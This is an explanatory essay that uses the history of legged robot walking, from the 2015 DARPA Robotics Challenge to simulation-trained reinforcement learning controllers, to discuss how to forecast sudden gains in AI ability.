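# What the history of robot walking teaches about forecasting sudden gains in AI ability

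## What makes walking hard for a robot, and what does "sudden progress" mean?

Legged locomotion is movement on legs, such as walking, running, climbing, and recovering from a push or a slip. In June 2015 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held the finals of a contest for disaster-response robots in Pomona, California. Only a few of the 24 robots got through the course on their feet, as Popular Science reported in *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*. In April 2026 a two-legged robot ran a half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human record, according to Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). That August another ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58, according to AsiaOne's *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026). Could a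 careful observer have predicted this progress, and what does the answer imply for judging, from what robots do badly today, when they will become generally capable?

### Balance on feet that can only push

A factory robot arm is bolted to the floor, so the floor takes the reaction when its motors push. A walking robot isn't attached to anything, so fully describing its pose takes one number for each joint and six more, three for the position of the trunk and three for its orientation. Motors turn the joints, but no motor acts directly on those six, so roboticists call the trunk a "floating base". *Physical AI* (2026) treats this as central to the mechanics of legged robots.

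Only forces from outside can steer the trunk. *Modeling and Control of Legged Robots*, a textbook chapter, starts from Newton's law for the robot as a whole:

mass × acceleration of the centre of mass = weight + sum of the contact forces

When no foot is on the ground, the last term is zero, and the centre of mass follows the path of a thrown stone whatever the motors do. The robot can still turn itself in the air by swinging its limbs, as a falling cat does. A foot on the ground gives the robot some control over its centre of mass, but the foot can push on the floor and cannot pull on it, so the body cannot accelerate downward faster than gravity. Friction also limits the sideways force to the upward force multiplied by the friction coefficient. If the body stays at the same height, its horizontal acceleration can reach only about 6 metres per second squared on a floor with a coefficient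 of 0.6, and about 1 on a slippery floor with a coefficient of 0.1.

*Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024), a set of MIT course notes, compares a walking robot to a spacecraft. Holding a spacecraft in position is a fairly easy control problem if it has plenty of thrusters. A walking robot is like a spacecraft with only two weak thrusters, its feet. It can move them only while they are off, and only at a limited speed, and they can fire only in certain places, the patches of ground where a foot can stand. The controller must therefore make yes-or-no decisions, giving up a thruster for a moment to have it somewhere better later, and the mathematics that handles smooth adjustments well works poorly for such choices.

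Meanwhile the body is falling. Let x be the horizontal position of the centre of mass, h its height, and p the centre of pressure, which is the average point through which the ground pushes back. If the height stays constant and the robot does not swing its limbs, then

horizontal acceleration = (g/h) × (x − p)

where g is the acceleration of gravity. The acceleration points away from p. A centre of mass slightly ahead of p therefore speeds up forward, which puts it further ahead, which speeds it up more. The robot can fight this by pressing on its toes, which moves p forward, but p can never leave the area that the feet in contact enclose.

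The error grows exponentially at the rate ω = √(g/h). For a centre of mass one metre up, ω is about 3.1 per second, so the error doubles roughly every 0.22 seconds. *Modeling and Control of Legged Robots* considers a robot at the edge of a cliff, with nowhere further to step. If its centre of mass crosses the edge at speed v, then t seconds later it is at least (v/ω) sinh(ωt) beyond the edge. At a height of one metre and a speed of 10 centimetres per second, that is more than 36 centimetres after one second. Small robots have even less time, since the error doubles every 0.12 seconds when the centre of mass is 30 centimetres up.

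The same model shows where to step. A robot whose centre of mass is at x and moving at speed v can come to rest over the point x + v/ω, which engineers call the capture point. If a shove leaves the body moving at half a metre per second, that point is 16 centimetres ahead, and a long enough foot may already cover it. A shove twice as hard puts the point 32 centimetres ahead, past the toes of a human-sized foot, so the robot has to step or swing its arms and trunk.

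Every step also changes the equations. In the usual rigid model, a foot in the air exerts no force, and a foot on the ground can push with any force but cannot sink. Two feet give four combinations of contact, or sixteen if heel and toe make contact separately, and sliding adds more. Roboticists call this mixture of smooth motion and abrupt switches "hybrid". *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024) lists it with instability among the basic difficulties of the field. At touchdown the foot's velocity drops to zero almost at once, and predicting how the rest of the body moves when several points hit together is still a research problem. Engineers mostly assume that the foot lands and sticks, though real feet do not always stick.

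Engineers usually cannot compute the full set of states from which a robot can still avoid falling. Under many realistic models of disturbance, the robot is certain to fall eventually, so a useful measure of how well it walks is the average time between falls.

### Two ways to build a controller

A controller is the program that turns sensor readings into joint commands, many times a second. In model-based control, engineers write down equations of the robot's motion and the computer works out commands from them, often by repeatedly solving an optimization problem as the robot moves. Tedrake describes a common pipeline, which goes back to walkers such as Honda's ASIMO. The program plans where the feet will go, then how the centre of mass should move over those footsteps, then which joint motions produce both. Splitting the problem this way makes it solvable, but the footstep planner doesn't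 model the robot's dynamics and so has to plan cautiously, and the centre-of-mass planner can't properly account for the limits of individual joints.

Reinforcement learning (RL) uses trial and error instead of a plan. The resulting controller, called a policy, is a function with adjustable numbers, now usually a neural network. Tan (2023), in the Stanford lecture *Reinforcement Learning on Legged Robots*, gives a small example for a four-legged robot with eight motors. The inputs are the eight motor angles, the body's roll and pitch, and the previous command, each over the last six time steps, for a total of 108 numbers. The output is the eight angles to which the motors should move next.

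The designer gives each moment of the robot's behaviour a numerical score, called the reward, and RL adjusts the policy to make the expected total as large as possible. Suppose the reward is forward speed in metres per second, added up 50 times a second, and a fall ends the trial. A robot that lunges at 2 metres per second and falls after one second collects 100 points, while one that walks at 1 metre per second for ten seconds collects 500. RL therefore favours policies that keep the robot balanced, even though the reward has no term for balance.

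A robot that learns to walk by trial and error falls many times, and on a physical robot these falls are slow, expensive and dangerous. Most researchers therefore use a virtual robot in a simulator, which is software that computes how the robot moves and touches the ground in small time steps. If a foot is 2 millimetres above the floor and moving down at 1 metre per second, and the simulator advances 5 milliseconds at a time, the foot would be 3 millimetres inside the floor at the next step. To prevent this, the software has to supply a contact force. Early simulators often treated the floor as a stiff spring, while many newer ones don't let the foot enter the floor at all. Neither method exactly reproduces real contact, such as that between a rubber sole and wet concrete.

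These differences cause the sim-to-real gap, the performance that a controller loses when it moves from the simulator to a physical robot. Tan's list of causes includes poor contact models, motors that behave differently from their mathematical description, and latency, the delay between a sensor reading and the robot's response. If the simulator leaves out a delay of 0.04 seconds, a figure from one of Tan's slides, the policy learns to correct the body's current position but on the real robot corrects its position from 0.04 seconds earlier. In that time, the error grows by about 13 percent for a one-metre-high body, so each correction is a little late and a little too weak.

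Model-based control and RL both look for the commands that score best on a stated goal, as Ha and colleagues point out. An RL policy trained in simulation also depends on equations that engineers wrote, since the simulator uses them. The two approaches differ in when they do most of their computing. A model-based controller typically does it while the robot is walking, with only milliseconds to finish, and has trouble with uncertain contact and camera images. RL does nearly all of it beforehand, so the robot only has to run one quick pass through a network. The designer can also vary the simulated robot and its terrain during training, so that the policy encounters uncertainty before it controls the real robot.

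### Three meanings of "sudden"

When people call the improvement of these robots sudden, they may mean that performance jumped above its earlier trend, that steady progress passed a threshold people care about, or that the public noticed late. More than one of these can be true, but evidence for one often isn't evidence for another.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, calls a jump off the trend a discontinuity and measures it in years of progress at the earlier rate. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) gives an example in which a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group counts discontinuities of 10 to 100 years as moderate and longer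 ones as large.

Showing a jump of this kind takes a long series of earlier measurements of the same thing and a defensible choice of trend curve. The choice of curve can determine whether a jump appears at all. AI Impacts found eleven moderate discontinuities in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 when it used the usual straight-line or exponential trends, but none when it used a hyperbolic one. The result also depends on how large a jump must be to count. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives computer chess in 2007 as an example of a discontinuity, worth a little over five years of earlier progress. The longer investigation, which counts only jumps worth at least ten years, lists none for chess between 1984 and 2018.

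A trend can also steepen without jumping. Land speed records show no discontinuity of more than ten years' progress against a single straight-line trend, yet around the arrival of jet-propelled cars the average gain rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year. A forecaster extrapolating the old trend would have been badly wrong within a few years, so changes in slope deserve as much attention as jumps. Progress can also be fast without being discontinuous. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects very powerful AI to come before incredibly powerful AI, but whose idea of continuity does not require years between them. For running robots, the equivalent would be a set of somewhat slower predecessors, even if they came only months before the record-breakers.

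Crossing a line, by contrast, requires no change in the trend. A robot might fall on average once in 100 steps and become ten times more reliable every year. Its chance of finishing a 1,000-step course without falling would be about 1 in 23,000 in the first year, 37 percent in the second and 90 percent in the third. The finishing rate would rise from almost zero to 90 percent in two years, even though falls per step decreased by the same factor each year. Showing that a sudden gain happened this way requires the underlying measure as well as the headline one, and a check that the underlying measure's slope did not change as the robot reached the line. A human world record is a line of this sort, since passing it attracts news coverage but has no special significance in the mechanics of running.

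Progress can seem sudden because the public hears of it late. To establish this, we need to compare the date when specialists first demonstrated or published a result with the date when people outside the field heard of it. Coverage of the 2015 finals of DARPA's Robotics Challenge shows how such a lag can begin. On 8 June 2015, *Watch the world's most nimble robots suffer spectacular faceplants* (Kedmey and Fitzpatrick, 2015) likened the contest's "nimble" winner to a toddler. The same day, Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA's Robotics Challenge* (2015) included a spectator's complaint that the video of the falls left out the cheers when a robot completed a task. This is fair evidence that the coverage was lopsided, but weak evidence that anyone in the stands foresaw a sprint record. Only a dated record of what specialists had achieved and expected could show that.

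### Forecasts, leading indicators and reference classes

A forecast is a claim about the future that names an outcome and a date precisely enough to turn out wrong, preferably with a probability. "There is a 10 percent chance that a two-legged robot will run 100 metres in under 9.58 seconds before the end of 2026" is a forecast, while "Robots will soon run well" is too vague to be one. The event happened, but that alone does not make the 10 percent a mistake. With a hundred such forecasts from the same person, one can check whether about a tenth of the events they rated at 10 percent happened.

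A leading indicator is something measurable that changes before the capability does. If policies improve with practice, one candidate is the amount of simulated practice that a dollar buys, since it could rise for years before a robot walks any better. In hindsight, it is easy to find some quantity that rose before any success, so a quantity should count as a leading indicator only if an observer at the time had a reason to watch it and ignore the others that were also rising.

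A reference class is a set of past cases used to judge a new one. AI Impacts built one to estimate how often AI progress might jump. Of the 38 trends it examined, 12 contained at least one discontinuity that was both large and a clear break with the earlier pattern. Only 1.4 percent of new data points in a trend were discontinuities of that kind, so a trend is much more likely to contain a jump somewhere than to jump at the next result. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the group looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

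Using robot walking to forecast progress in another robot skill, such as using hands, means relying on a single case. How useful that case is depends on whether the other skill also has a simulator good enough to practise in and a reward as easy to define as forward speed.

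## How well did legged robots walk before they were trained in simulation?

By the 1980s engineers had built machines that balanced, hopped and ran under hand-written control programs, and parts of those programs were still in use in 2018. Such programs could take four-legged robots over rough ground outdoors. The two-legged robots at the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge finals in Pomona used the same ideas, but many of them fell over.

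### A rule for where to put the foot

Marc Raibert, who later founded Boston Dynamics, built robots in the 1980s that hopped on one leg. A one-legged robot can't stand still, so it has to balance by moving. Raibert split the control problem into three parts that hardly interfered with each other. The push of the leg at each bounce set the height of the hop. The hip motor kept the body upright, and did so only while the foot was on the ground, when friction gave it something to push against. The place where the foot landed set the speed:

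distance of foot ahead of hip = v × T/2 + k × (v − desired speed)

Here v is the forward speed, T is the time the foot stays on the ground, and k is a constant the engineer tunes. The first term puts the foot in the middle of the ground the body will cross during the bounce. The body is then behind the foot for half the time, which slows it, and ahead of the foot for the other half, which speeds it up by the same amount. At 1 metre per second, with T at 0.2 seconds, the foot lands 10 centimetres ahead of the body. If the desired speed is 0.8 metres per second and k is 0.1 seconds, the foot lands 12 centimetres ahead, so the body spends longer behind it and slows down.

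The rule takes almost no computing and needs no map of the ground, because each landing corrects the errors from the previous one. It is based on a model of a weight on a massless, springy leg, which informed the design of legged robots for decades, according to Scientific American's *The Clumsy Quest to Perfect the Walking Robot*.

Boston Dynamics took legged robots outdoors in the mid-2000s with BigDog, an engine-powered four-legged robot that DARPA funded as a possible pack animal for soldiers. BigDog walked through mud and snow, and in its best-known video it skidded on ice and took a hard kick without falling. The videos are good evidence of what BigDog could do, but because the company chose which footage to publish, they are poor evidence of how often it failed.

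### The flat-footed alternative

Honda's engineers instead planned the motion of ASIMO, a two-legged robot unveiled in 2000, so that the zero-moment point stayed inside the foot. This is the point about which the forces from the ground do not tip the foot. On flat ground it is the same as the centre of pressure, p in the falling-body equation. While p stays clear of the foot's edges, the foot stays flat and the leg above it behaves much like a factory arm bolted to the floor, which engineers already knew how to control.

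This approach limits the robot's agility. If the centre of mass is one metre above the ground and directly over the ankle, and the heel reaches 10 centimetres behind the ankle, the centre of pressure can move back by at most 10 centimetres. The body can then accelerate forward at only about 1 metre per second squared. Planners also tended to hold the hips at a constant height to keep the equation simple, which made the robot walk with bent knees and waste energy.

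The most cautious form of this walking always keeps the robot's centre of mass within the area over its feet. Andy Ruina, a mechanical engineer at Cornell, told Scientific American that such methods treat walking "as a perturbation of standing still". Most of the robots in Pomona walked in a slightly less cautious way.

### How one controller took a step

*The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Spenko, Buerger and Iagnemma, 2018) collects technical reports from many of the teams. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) finished second with Atlas, a two-legged hydraulic robot made by Boston Dynamics, and its report is detailed enough for a reader to follow a single step from start to finish.

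A human operator marked a goal and a walking direction on a three-dimensional display, and the program laid out footsteps to the goal. For each footstep, it fitted a plane to the laser-scan points near the planned centre and set the foot's height and tilt to match. On rubble, the footstep was often slightly wrong, and the operator moved it by hand. The program then planned a path for the capture point, the spot over which the robot could come to rest. As the robot walked, feedback kept the capture point near that path.

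Each step took about two seconds, with 1.2 seconds to swing one foot and 0.8 to shift the weight to the other. For three quarters of the swing, the robot could have come to rest on the standing foot alone. If the capture point ran more than 5 centimetres ahead of the plan, the program put the swinging foot down sooner. It kept the planned foothold because the team judged that a misplaced foot was the greater danger in clutter. Raibert's hoppers instead corrected their speed by moving the foot at every landing.

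A joint team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon University (WPI-CMU) also used an Atlas, and walked it even more slowly, taking one 40-centimetre step every four seconds. In *No Falls, No Resets*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues explain that the slow pace let the operator pause the robot at any point. Their program replanned the path of the centre of mass during each step, looking two footsteps ahead. A separate optimization then found the joint commands that followed the path most closely while obeying the laws of motion. The same controller could walk reliably at 0.4 metres per second, four times the speed the team chose for the contest.

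The team's best safeguard was a small correction to the capture point for steady outside pushes, which move the point by force × height ÷ weight. For a 175-kilogram Atlas with its centre of mass a metre up, a push of 100 newtons moves it about 6 centimetres. The program estimated the push from the robot's motion and froze the robot when the corrected point came too close to the edge of the area around the feet. During the second run at the finals, a forearm failed, jammed the drill into the wall and began to push the robot over backwards. The program froze the robot in time, and the operator recovered it.

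### The finals of June 2015

Each team had two runs, on 5 and 6 June, and DARPA ranked it on the better one. The robot had an hour to drive a small vehicle, get out of it, go through a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, carry out a surprise task, cross rubble and climb four steps. Each task was worth one point. Operators couldn't see the course. During the indoor tasks between the door and the stairs, DARPA limited the main data link to one-second bursts with gaps of up to 30 seconds, but left on a very slow link of 9,600 bits per second. The gaps shrank as the hour passed and ended after about 45 minutes.

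DARPA's own account, in the volume by Spenko and colleagues, counts 23 competing teams, where other accounts say 24 or 25. Three teams completed all eight tasks, ten completed more than half, and four scored nothing. Seven teams completed at least seven tasks:

| Team | How the robot got around | Tasks | Time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST | two legs, with wheels at knees and feet | 8 | 44:28 |
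| IHMC | two legs (Atlas) | 8 | 50:26 |
| Tartan Rescue | four limbs with tracks | 8 | 55:15 |
| NimbRo Rescue | four legs with wheels | 7 | 34:00 |
| RoboSimian | four limbs, walking or rolling | 7 | 47:59 |
| MIT | two legs (Atlas) | 7 | 50:25 |
| WPI-CMU | two legs (Atlas) | 7 | 56:06 |

In informal tests, a person of no special fitness finished the course in about two minutes, some twenty times faster than the winner.

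DARPA counted 26 falls, 14 on the first day and 12 on the second, and noted that this was just over half the number of runs. The share of runs that included a fall must have been lower, since IHMC's robot fell twice in its first run. Only one robot, Tartan Rescue's CHIMP, got up again without help. After every other first-day fall, people lifted the robot upright with a gantry, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DRC Finals CMU CHIMP Gets Up After Fall*.

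Robots that could rest on a stable base fell less often. An evaluation in the same volume found that they fell in 2.4 percent of their attempts at tasks involving movement, compared with 10.3 percent for robots that always had to balance. In tasks for the hands, the balancing robots fell in 6.7 percent of attempts, while the stable ones never fell. Two of the seven teams whose robots had a stable base still scored nothing.

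The winning team, from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), avoided walking on most of the course. Its leader, Jun Ho Oh, had planned for the robot to walk the whole way, but a colleague talked him out of it after repeated trouble in testing. On flat ground the robot knelt and rolled on wheels at its knees and feet. For the rubble task, KAIST chose a strip of loose debris over tilted cinder blocks, turned the robot's upper body to face backwards, and used the soles of its feet as a plough. The team later complained that the debris was too easy, according to Robohub. The robot did climb the stairs on its legs. Oh told Scientific American that he avoided walking elsewhere because even when a robot walks without trouble 99 times out of 100 in the lab, the one failure causes the problems outside it.

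IHMC's results fit that remark. Before the finals, its robot completed 13 practice runs without a failure on a rubble course 34 percent higher and 40 percent longer than DARPA's. On the first day of the finals in Pomona, it fell at the cinder blocks. Thirteen successes in a row are less convincing than they sound, because a robot that fails one run in five would still manage them about one time in eighteen.

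### What the teams blamed

After the contest, Christopher Atkeson of the WPI-CMU team asked all the teams to report what had gone wrong. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, the resulting post-mortem by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, focuses mainly on operator errors. Each of the top six teams made at least one major operator error that led to a fall, a long delay, a failed task or a reset (a stop for people to reposition the robot). Operator errors explained "a large fraction" of all errors, though the paper gives no percentage.

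The teams listed many other causes. IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU all had software bugs that months of testing had missed, and IHMC's helped cause a fall on the stairs. A Japanese team's robot misjudged the height of the ground by 4 centimetres and fell as it came off the rubble. KAIST had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with, and CHIMP had trouble with changes in friction. The Atlas robots ran for hours, or at most days, between hardware failures, and their forearm motors overheated and shut down.

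WPI-CMU also had a reason to look into speed, because its two-legged robot completed both runs without a fall or a reset, while CHIMP, whose operators were trying for a fast time, fell even though it was designed so that they would not have to worry about falling. Atkeson and colleagues found that operators made mistakes because they hurried, but found no case in which a robot fell because it was moving too fast to control.

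This evidence is limited because the reports were voluntary and the team that collected them had itself chosen to go slowly. "Operator error" also partly reflects weaknesses in the controller. When a person has to correct the position of each foot on the rubble, a misplaced foot counts as that person's mistake, even though a better controller would not have needed the correction or would have kept the robot upright without it. The post-mortem supports the claim that operators were the weakest part of these systems, but it does not show that the robots walked well.

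### Was the walking pathetic?

After the falls, one journalist called the whole event a bust, and some of the results support that view. None of the two-legged robots that fell got up without help, and a robot that people have to rescue is little use in a nuclear accident, the case DARPA had in mind.

The finals are a poor measure, however, of how well legged robots could walk in 2015. They tested long chains of tasks, and a robot with a 95 percent chance of success at each one would complete all eight only 66 percent of the time. Teams earned the fewest points for cutting the wall, which robots do with their hands. Much of the slowness came from people trying to work out from limited data what the robot was facing, and IHMC reported that the operator alone took up 65 percent of its time on the course. The robots did more than they had 18 months earlier, at the trials of December 2013, when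 safety lines caught any that fell and only two of sixteen teams crossed the whole rubble course without help.

Other robots of the time walked much better. ATRIAS, a headless two-legged machine at Oregon State University built around the weight-on-a-spring model, could trip over an obstacle it had no way to see and keep going. According to Scientific American, no two-legged robot in Pomona could do that. ATRIAS could do little else, and students steered it with a pole. In February 2016, eight months after the finals, Boston Dynamics released a video of a redesigned Atlas that opened a door, walked over snowy, uneven ground, regained its balance when its feet slipped, and stood up after falling on its face. Ruina called it "a game changer". The company did not publish its method or the number of failed attempts, so the video shows that such walking was possible but not how reliable it was.

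The best legged robots of 2015 and early 2016 already balanced well, so "pathetic" is the wrong word for their balance. It is closer to the truth for their reliability outside the lab, with nobody there to pick them up.

### Planning half a second ahead

The next advance in engineered walking was model predictive control (MPC), in which a program plans a short stretch of the future, carries out only the start of the plan, and then plans again from the robot's actual state. Zhang (2023), in *Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots*, uses MIT's four-legged Cheetah 3 of 2018 as the simplest example. Its controller treated the robot as a single rigid body, which Zhang calls a "potato", ignored the motion of the legs, and assumed that the robot stayed nearly level. These simplifications make the planning a convex problem, in which any solution that small changes can't improve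 is the best one overall. A computer can solve such a problem fast enough to keep up with the robot.

Cheetah 3's controller planned up to half a second ahead, calculating the force each standing foot should apply to the ground. It placed the swinging feet using Raibert's rule, which was by then more than thirty years old. The robot trotted, bounded and galloped at up to 3 metres per second, thirty times as fast as the WPI-CMU Atlas in Pomona, though Cheetah 3 had four legs and Atlas had two.

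For the later Atlas, Boston Dynamics used a more detailed model that also covered the limbs. Engineers computed template motions in advance with a slow optimization, and a faster one adapted them while the robot moved. The company also used the engineered approach in a commercial product, Spot, a four-legged inspection robot it began leasing in 2019. Zhang considers MPC a good choice for a product because its goals and limits are written out explicitly and come with guarantees.

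Those guarantees hold only as far as the model is accurate, and it is weakest at predicting contact. The plan assumes that certain feet will be on the ground at certain times, so a foot that hits a step early, or finds no ground where the map shows some, makes the rest of the plan wrong. Even when a foot lands or a hand touches a wall as planned, the number of forces in the optimization changes, which can make the joint commands jump and the robot shake. WPI-CMU's remedy was to keep the largest possible number of contacts in the optimization all the time and phase each one in or out gradually. Atkeson and colleagues suggest that this difficulty is why no robot at the finals held a stair railing or steadied itself against a wall, though the extra contact would have made the task physically easier.

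Slippery and soft ground were also difficult. The Atlas robots' feet had no sensors for sideways force or twisting, which limited what the team could do to prevent slips. Gravel, sand and snow shift underfoot, which breaks the assumption that the ground stays still. People press each foothold firm before putting their full weight on it, but the planning software of 2015 looked for footholds that were already good.

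### What each new terrain cost

When the model didn't fit, an engineer had to write something new. IHMC spent several weeks working out by trial and error how to get its robot out of the car. On the stairs, an Atlas's calf tended to hit the next step, so WPI-CMU turned the feet outwards and wrote a planner just for stairs, while other Atlas teams had their robots climb on their toes. In an earlier DARPA programme on four-legged robots, several research groups agreed that the best way off one kind of difficult terrain was to slide down on the belly. They had to program the slide and insert it into the plans by hand.

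These solutions transferred poorly to new sites. In that earlier programme, behaviours that had worked perfectly in a team's own laboratory failed or became erratic on a supposedly identical course at DARPA's test site, so handling a new terrain also meant tuning everything again on arrival. This evidence doesn't give the hours of work each terrain took, but it does show that improvement depended on how many situations skilled engineers had time to think about. Faster computers alone did little to reduce the number of situations they had to consider.

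By early 2024, Boston Dynamics had added reinforcement learning to Spot's walking software. A learned policy chose settings for the predictive controller, which still calculated the forces.

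## How does a controller trained in simulation come to work on a real robot?

Engineers who wrote walking controllers by hand had to work out a response to each kind of ground. When they train a controller in simulation, they define a score and a range of virtual robots and terrains, and the computer searches for the responses. Between 2018 and 2022, seven experiments took this approach from a small robot trotting across a laboratory floor to an hour-long hike on a Swiss mountain. Much of the work went into closing the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a robot behaves in simulation and in the real world.

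### The training loop

*Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes the whole loop for ANYmal, a four-legged robot that weighs about 32 kilograms and has three motors in each leg. At every step the policy receives the direction of gravity relative to the body, the body's height and velocity, the angle and speed of each joint, a short history of joint states, its own previous output, and a command such as a forward speed. Apart from the command and the previous output, these inputs all come from proprioception, which means the robot senses its own joints and body motion without cameras.

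The policy's output is a target angle for each of the 12 joints. A simple rule turns each target into a torque, the twisting force that the motor applies:

torque = k_p × (target angle − actual angle) − k_d × joint speed

The constant k_p sets how hard the motor pulls towards the target, and k_d damps the motion. On ANYmal, k_p was 50 newton-metres per radian and k_d was 0.1. If a knee is 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) short of its target and turning towards it at 5 radians per second, the torque is 50 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 5 = 9.5 newton-metres. The rule acts like a soft spring, so the joint often doesn't reach its target and doesn't need to. To push harder on the ground, the policy can set a target that would put the foot below the floor.

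Target angles also make the start of training easier. An untrained policy that outputs angles close to a standing pose already stands, while one that outputs torques directly mostly falls.

The simulator applies the torques, computes the robot's next state and gives the policy a reward. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) lists all ten terms of the reward used for the A1, a 12-kilogram four-legged robot made by Unitree. The policy gets 20 points per metre per second of forward speed, up to a cap of 0.35 metres per second, so at most 7 points per step. The other nine terms penalise drifting or turning, mechanical work, hard impacts, jerky torques, large outputs, fast joints, tilting, bouncing, and feet that slide while on the ground. Drifting sideways at 0.1 metres per second subtracts 21 × 0.1² = 0.21 points, and sliding one planted foot at half a metre per second subtracts 0.8 × 0.5²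 = 0.2.

These penalties can stop the robot from learning to walk. A robot that can't yet walk loses points by moving and earns almost none, and Kumar and colleagues found that their policy learned to stay in place. They adopted a remedy from Hwangbo and colleagues, who multiplied the penalties by a factor that starts at 0.3 and rises towards 1. Each update raises the old factor to the power 0.997, which gives 0.41 after 100 updates and 0.94 after 1,000. The robot first learns to move and then to move smoothly. This is a curriculum, a training plan that gets harder as the policy improves. A terrain curriculum adds higher steps and steeper slopes.

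The policy improves through policy-gradient updates. During training it draws each target angle at random from a bell curve around a preferred value. Suppose the preferred knee angle is 0.5 radians, the spread is 0.1, the draw is 0.6, and the trial then scores better than expected. The update moves the preferred angle towards 0.6, by an amount proportional to

(0.6 − 0.5) / 0.1² × (score obtained − score expected)

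If the trial scores worse than expected, the same formula moves the preferred angle away from 0.6. A single trial is weak evidence about one knee angle, because the other joints and steps also affected the score. Kumar and colleagues therefore averaged over 80,000 steps for each update and made 15,000 updates, for a total of 1.2 billion steps, or about 139 days of practice at the robot's 100 steps per second. The two algorithms that most of these teams used, Trust Region Policy Optimization and Proximal Policy Optimization, limit how far one update can change the policy, because a large change can ruin a gait that works.

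### Many virtual robots instead of one

A policy that practises on a single virtual robot can come to depend on details that the physical robot doesn't share. Domain randomization, which has forerunners in the 1990s, varies the simulator's physics and sensing from trial to trial. The training then maximizes

J(π) = E_{μ ~ p} [ E_{τ ~ (π, μ)} [ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ] ]

Here π is the policy, J(π) is its overall score, and μ is a list of physical properties of one virtual robot and its floor, such as mass and friction. The computer draws that list from the distribution p. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Biped Locomotion* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), for example, draws each property uniformly between a lower and an upper bound. A trial, τ, is everything that happens when policy π controls robot μ. E means "the average over", so the formula averages over trials and then over robots. The reward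 at step t is r_t, and the discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With Hwangbo and colleagues' value of 0.9988, a reward 5.8 seconds away counts half as much as an immediate one.

The computer can't try every possible robot, so it draws a sample and averages the scores. The example below uses four versions of a 12-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 30 centimetres up. The friction, payload and motor figures are within the ranges that Kumar and colleagues used, and the delays are within those in *Sim-to-Real* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), the earliest of the seven experiments. The scores, which are invented for illustration, are the metres covered in ten seconds, and a fall ends the trial.

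| Virtual robot | Friction | Payload | Motor strength | Delay | Fast policy | Careful policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 kg | 100% | 5 ms | 10 | 6 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 kg | 100% | 10 ms | 2 | 6 |
| C | 0.8 | 6 kg | 90% | 10 ms | 3 | 6 |
| D | 0.8 | 0 kg | 105% | 40 ms | 1 | 6 |
| Average | | | | | 4 | 6 |

The fast policy walks at 1 metre per second and accelerates its body at up to 4 metres per second squared. Robot B's floor has only enough grip for about 2.9, so its feet slide. Robot C weighs 50 percent more and has weaker motors, so under the torque rule its joints must lag about 1.67 times as far behind their targets to hold it up. Its legs sag, its feet clear the ground by less, and it trips. On robot D the error grows by about 26 percent during the delay. The policy's strong corrections arrive late, so the robot sways further each time until it topples. The careful policy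 takes shorter steps, lifts its feet higher and corrects more gently, so it covers 6 metres on every robot.

If training used only robot A, the fast policy would score higher, 10 to 6. Averaged over all four robots, the careful policy scores higher, 6 to 4, because extra speed on one robot rarely makes up for falling on several others. The physical robot doesn't have to match any of the four, as long as the policy can handle a range of conditions that includes the physical robot's.

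A high average doesn't guarantee good performance in rare cases. If 19 robots in 20 were like A and one was like D, the fast policy would average 9.55, and training would select it even though robots like D would fall. The designer's choice of p therefore determines which failures training allows.

Variation also shortens some walks, as when the careful policy gives up 4 metres on robot A. With wider ranges, the best compromise may be to creep or stand still, and on the hardest terrains an untrained policy falls so early that it learns little. A policy that could tell which robot it was controlling would score 10 on A and 6 on the others, for an average of 7. To recover some of the lost distance, researchers have measured the robot to narrow the ranges, trained a model of the parts that are hard to describe with equations, and trained policies that adapt while the robot walks.

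### Getting the motors right

Tan and colleagues worked with Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with eight motors. They rewarded the policy for distance covered, minus a small penalty for energy use. With the simulator's standard settings, the policy learned only a slow walk, and the physical robot fell immediately.

The team took a Minitaur apart, measured and weighed the pieces, and found two large errors in the simulator. A real motor's torque levels off as the current rises, and the standard model left this out, so the robot sank on its legs. The simulator also delivered sensor readings instantly, whereas on the robot they reached the policy 15 to 19 milliseconds late. After the team corrected both errors, training produced a gallop that nobody had specified. It ran at 1.34 metres per second in simulation and 1.18 on the robot, about as fast as a gallop experts had tuned by hand, and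 used 35 percent less power.

To find out what had closed the gap, the team trained three groups of 100 controllers to trot. One group used the standard simulator, another used it with random shoves, and the third used the corrected simulator with random shoves. The team then ran the best three from each group on the robot, three times each. All of them did well in simulation, but only those from the corrected simulator did comparably well on the robot. Training with shoves did not make up for a wrong model of the motors.

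Once the simulator was accurate, varying its physics helped. The team varied ten properties, including mass by 20 percent either way and friction from 0.5 to 1.25. The resulting controllers scored lower on average across many simulated test conditions, but their scores varied less, and the team advised varying the physics only where necessary. Giving the controller fewer inputs also helped. A controller that received only four numbers, the body's tilt and tilting speed in two directions, did worse in simulation than one that also received the motor angles, but better on the robot. With both measures, all nine test runs covered more than three metres. Each run lasted about six seconds on a flat floor, so the experiment provides little evidence about reliability.

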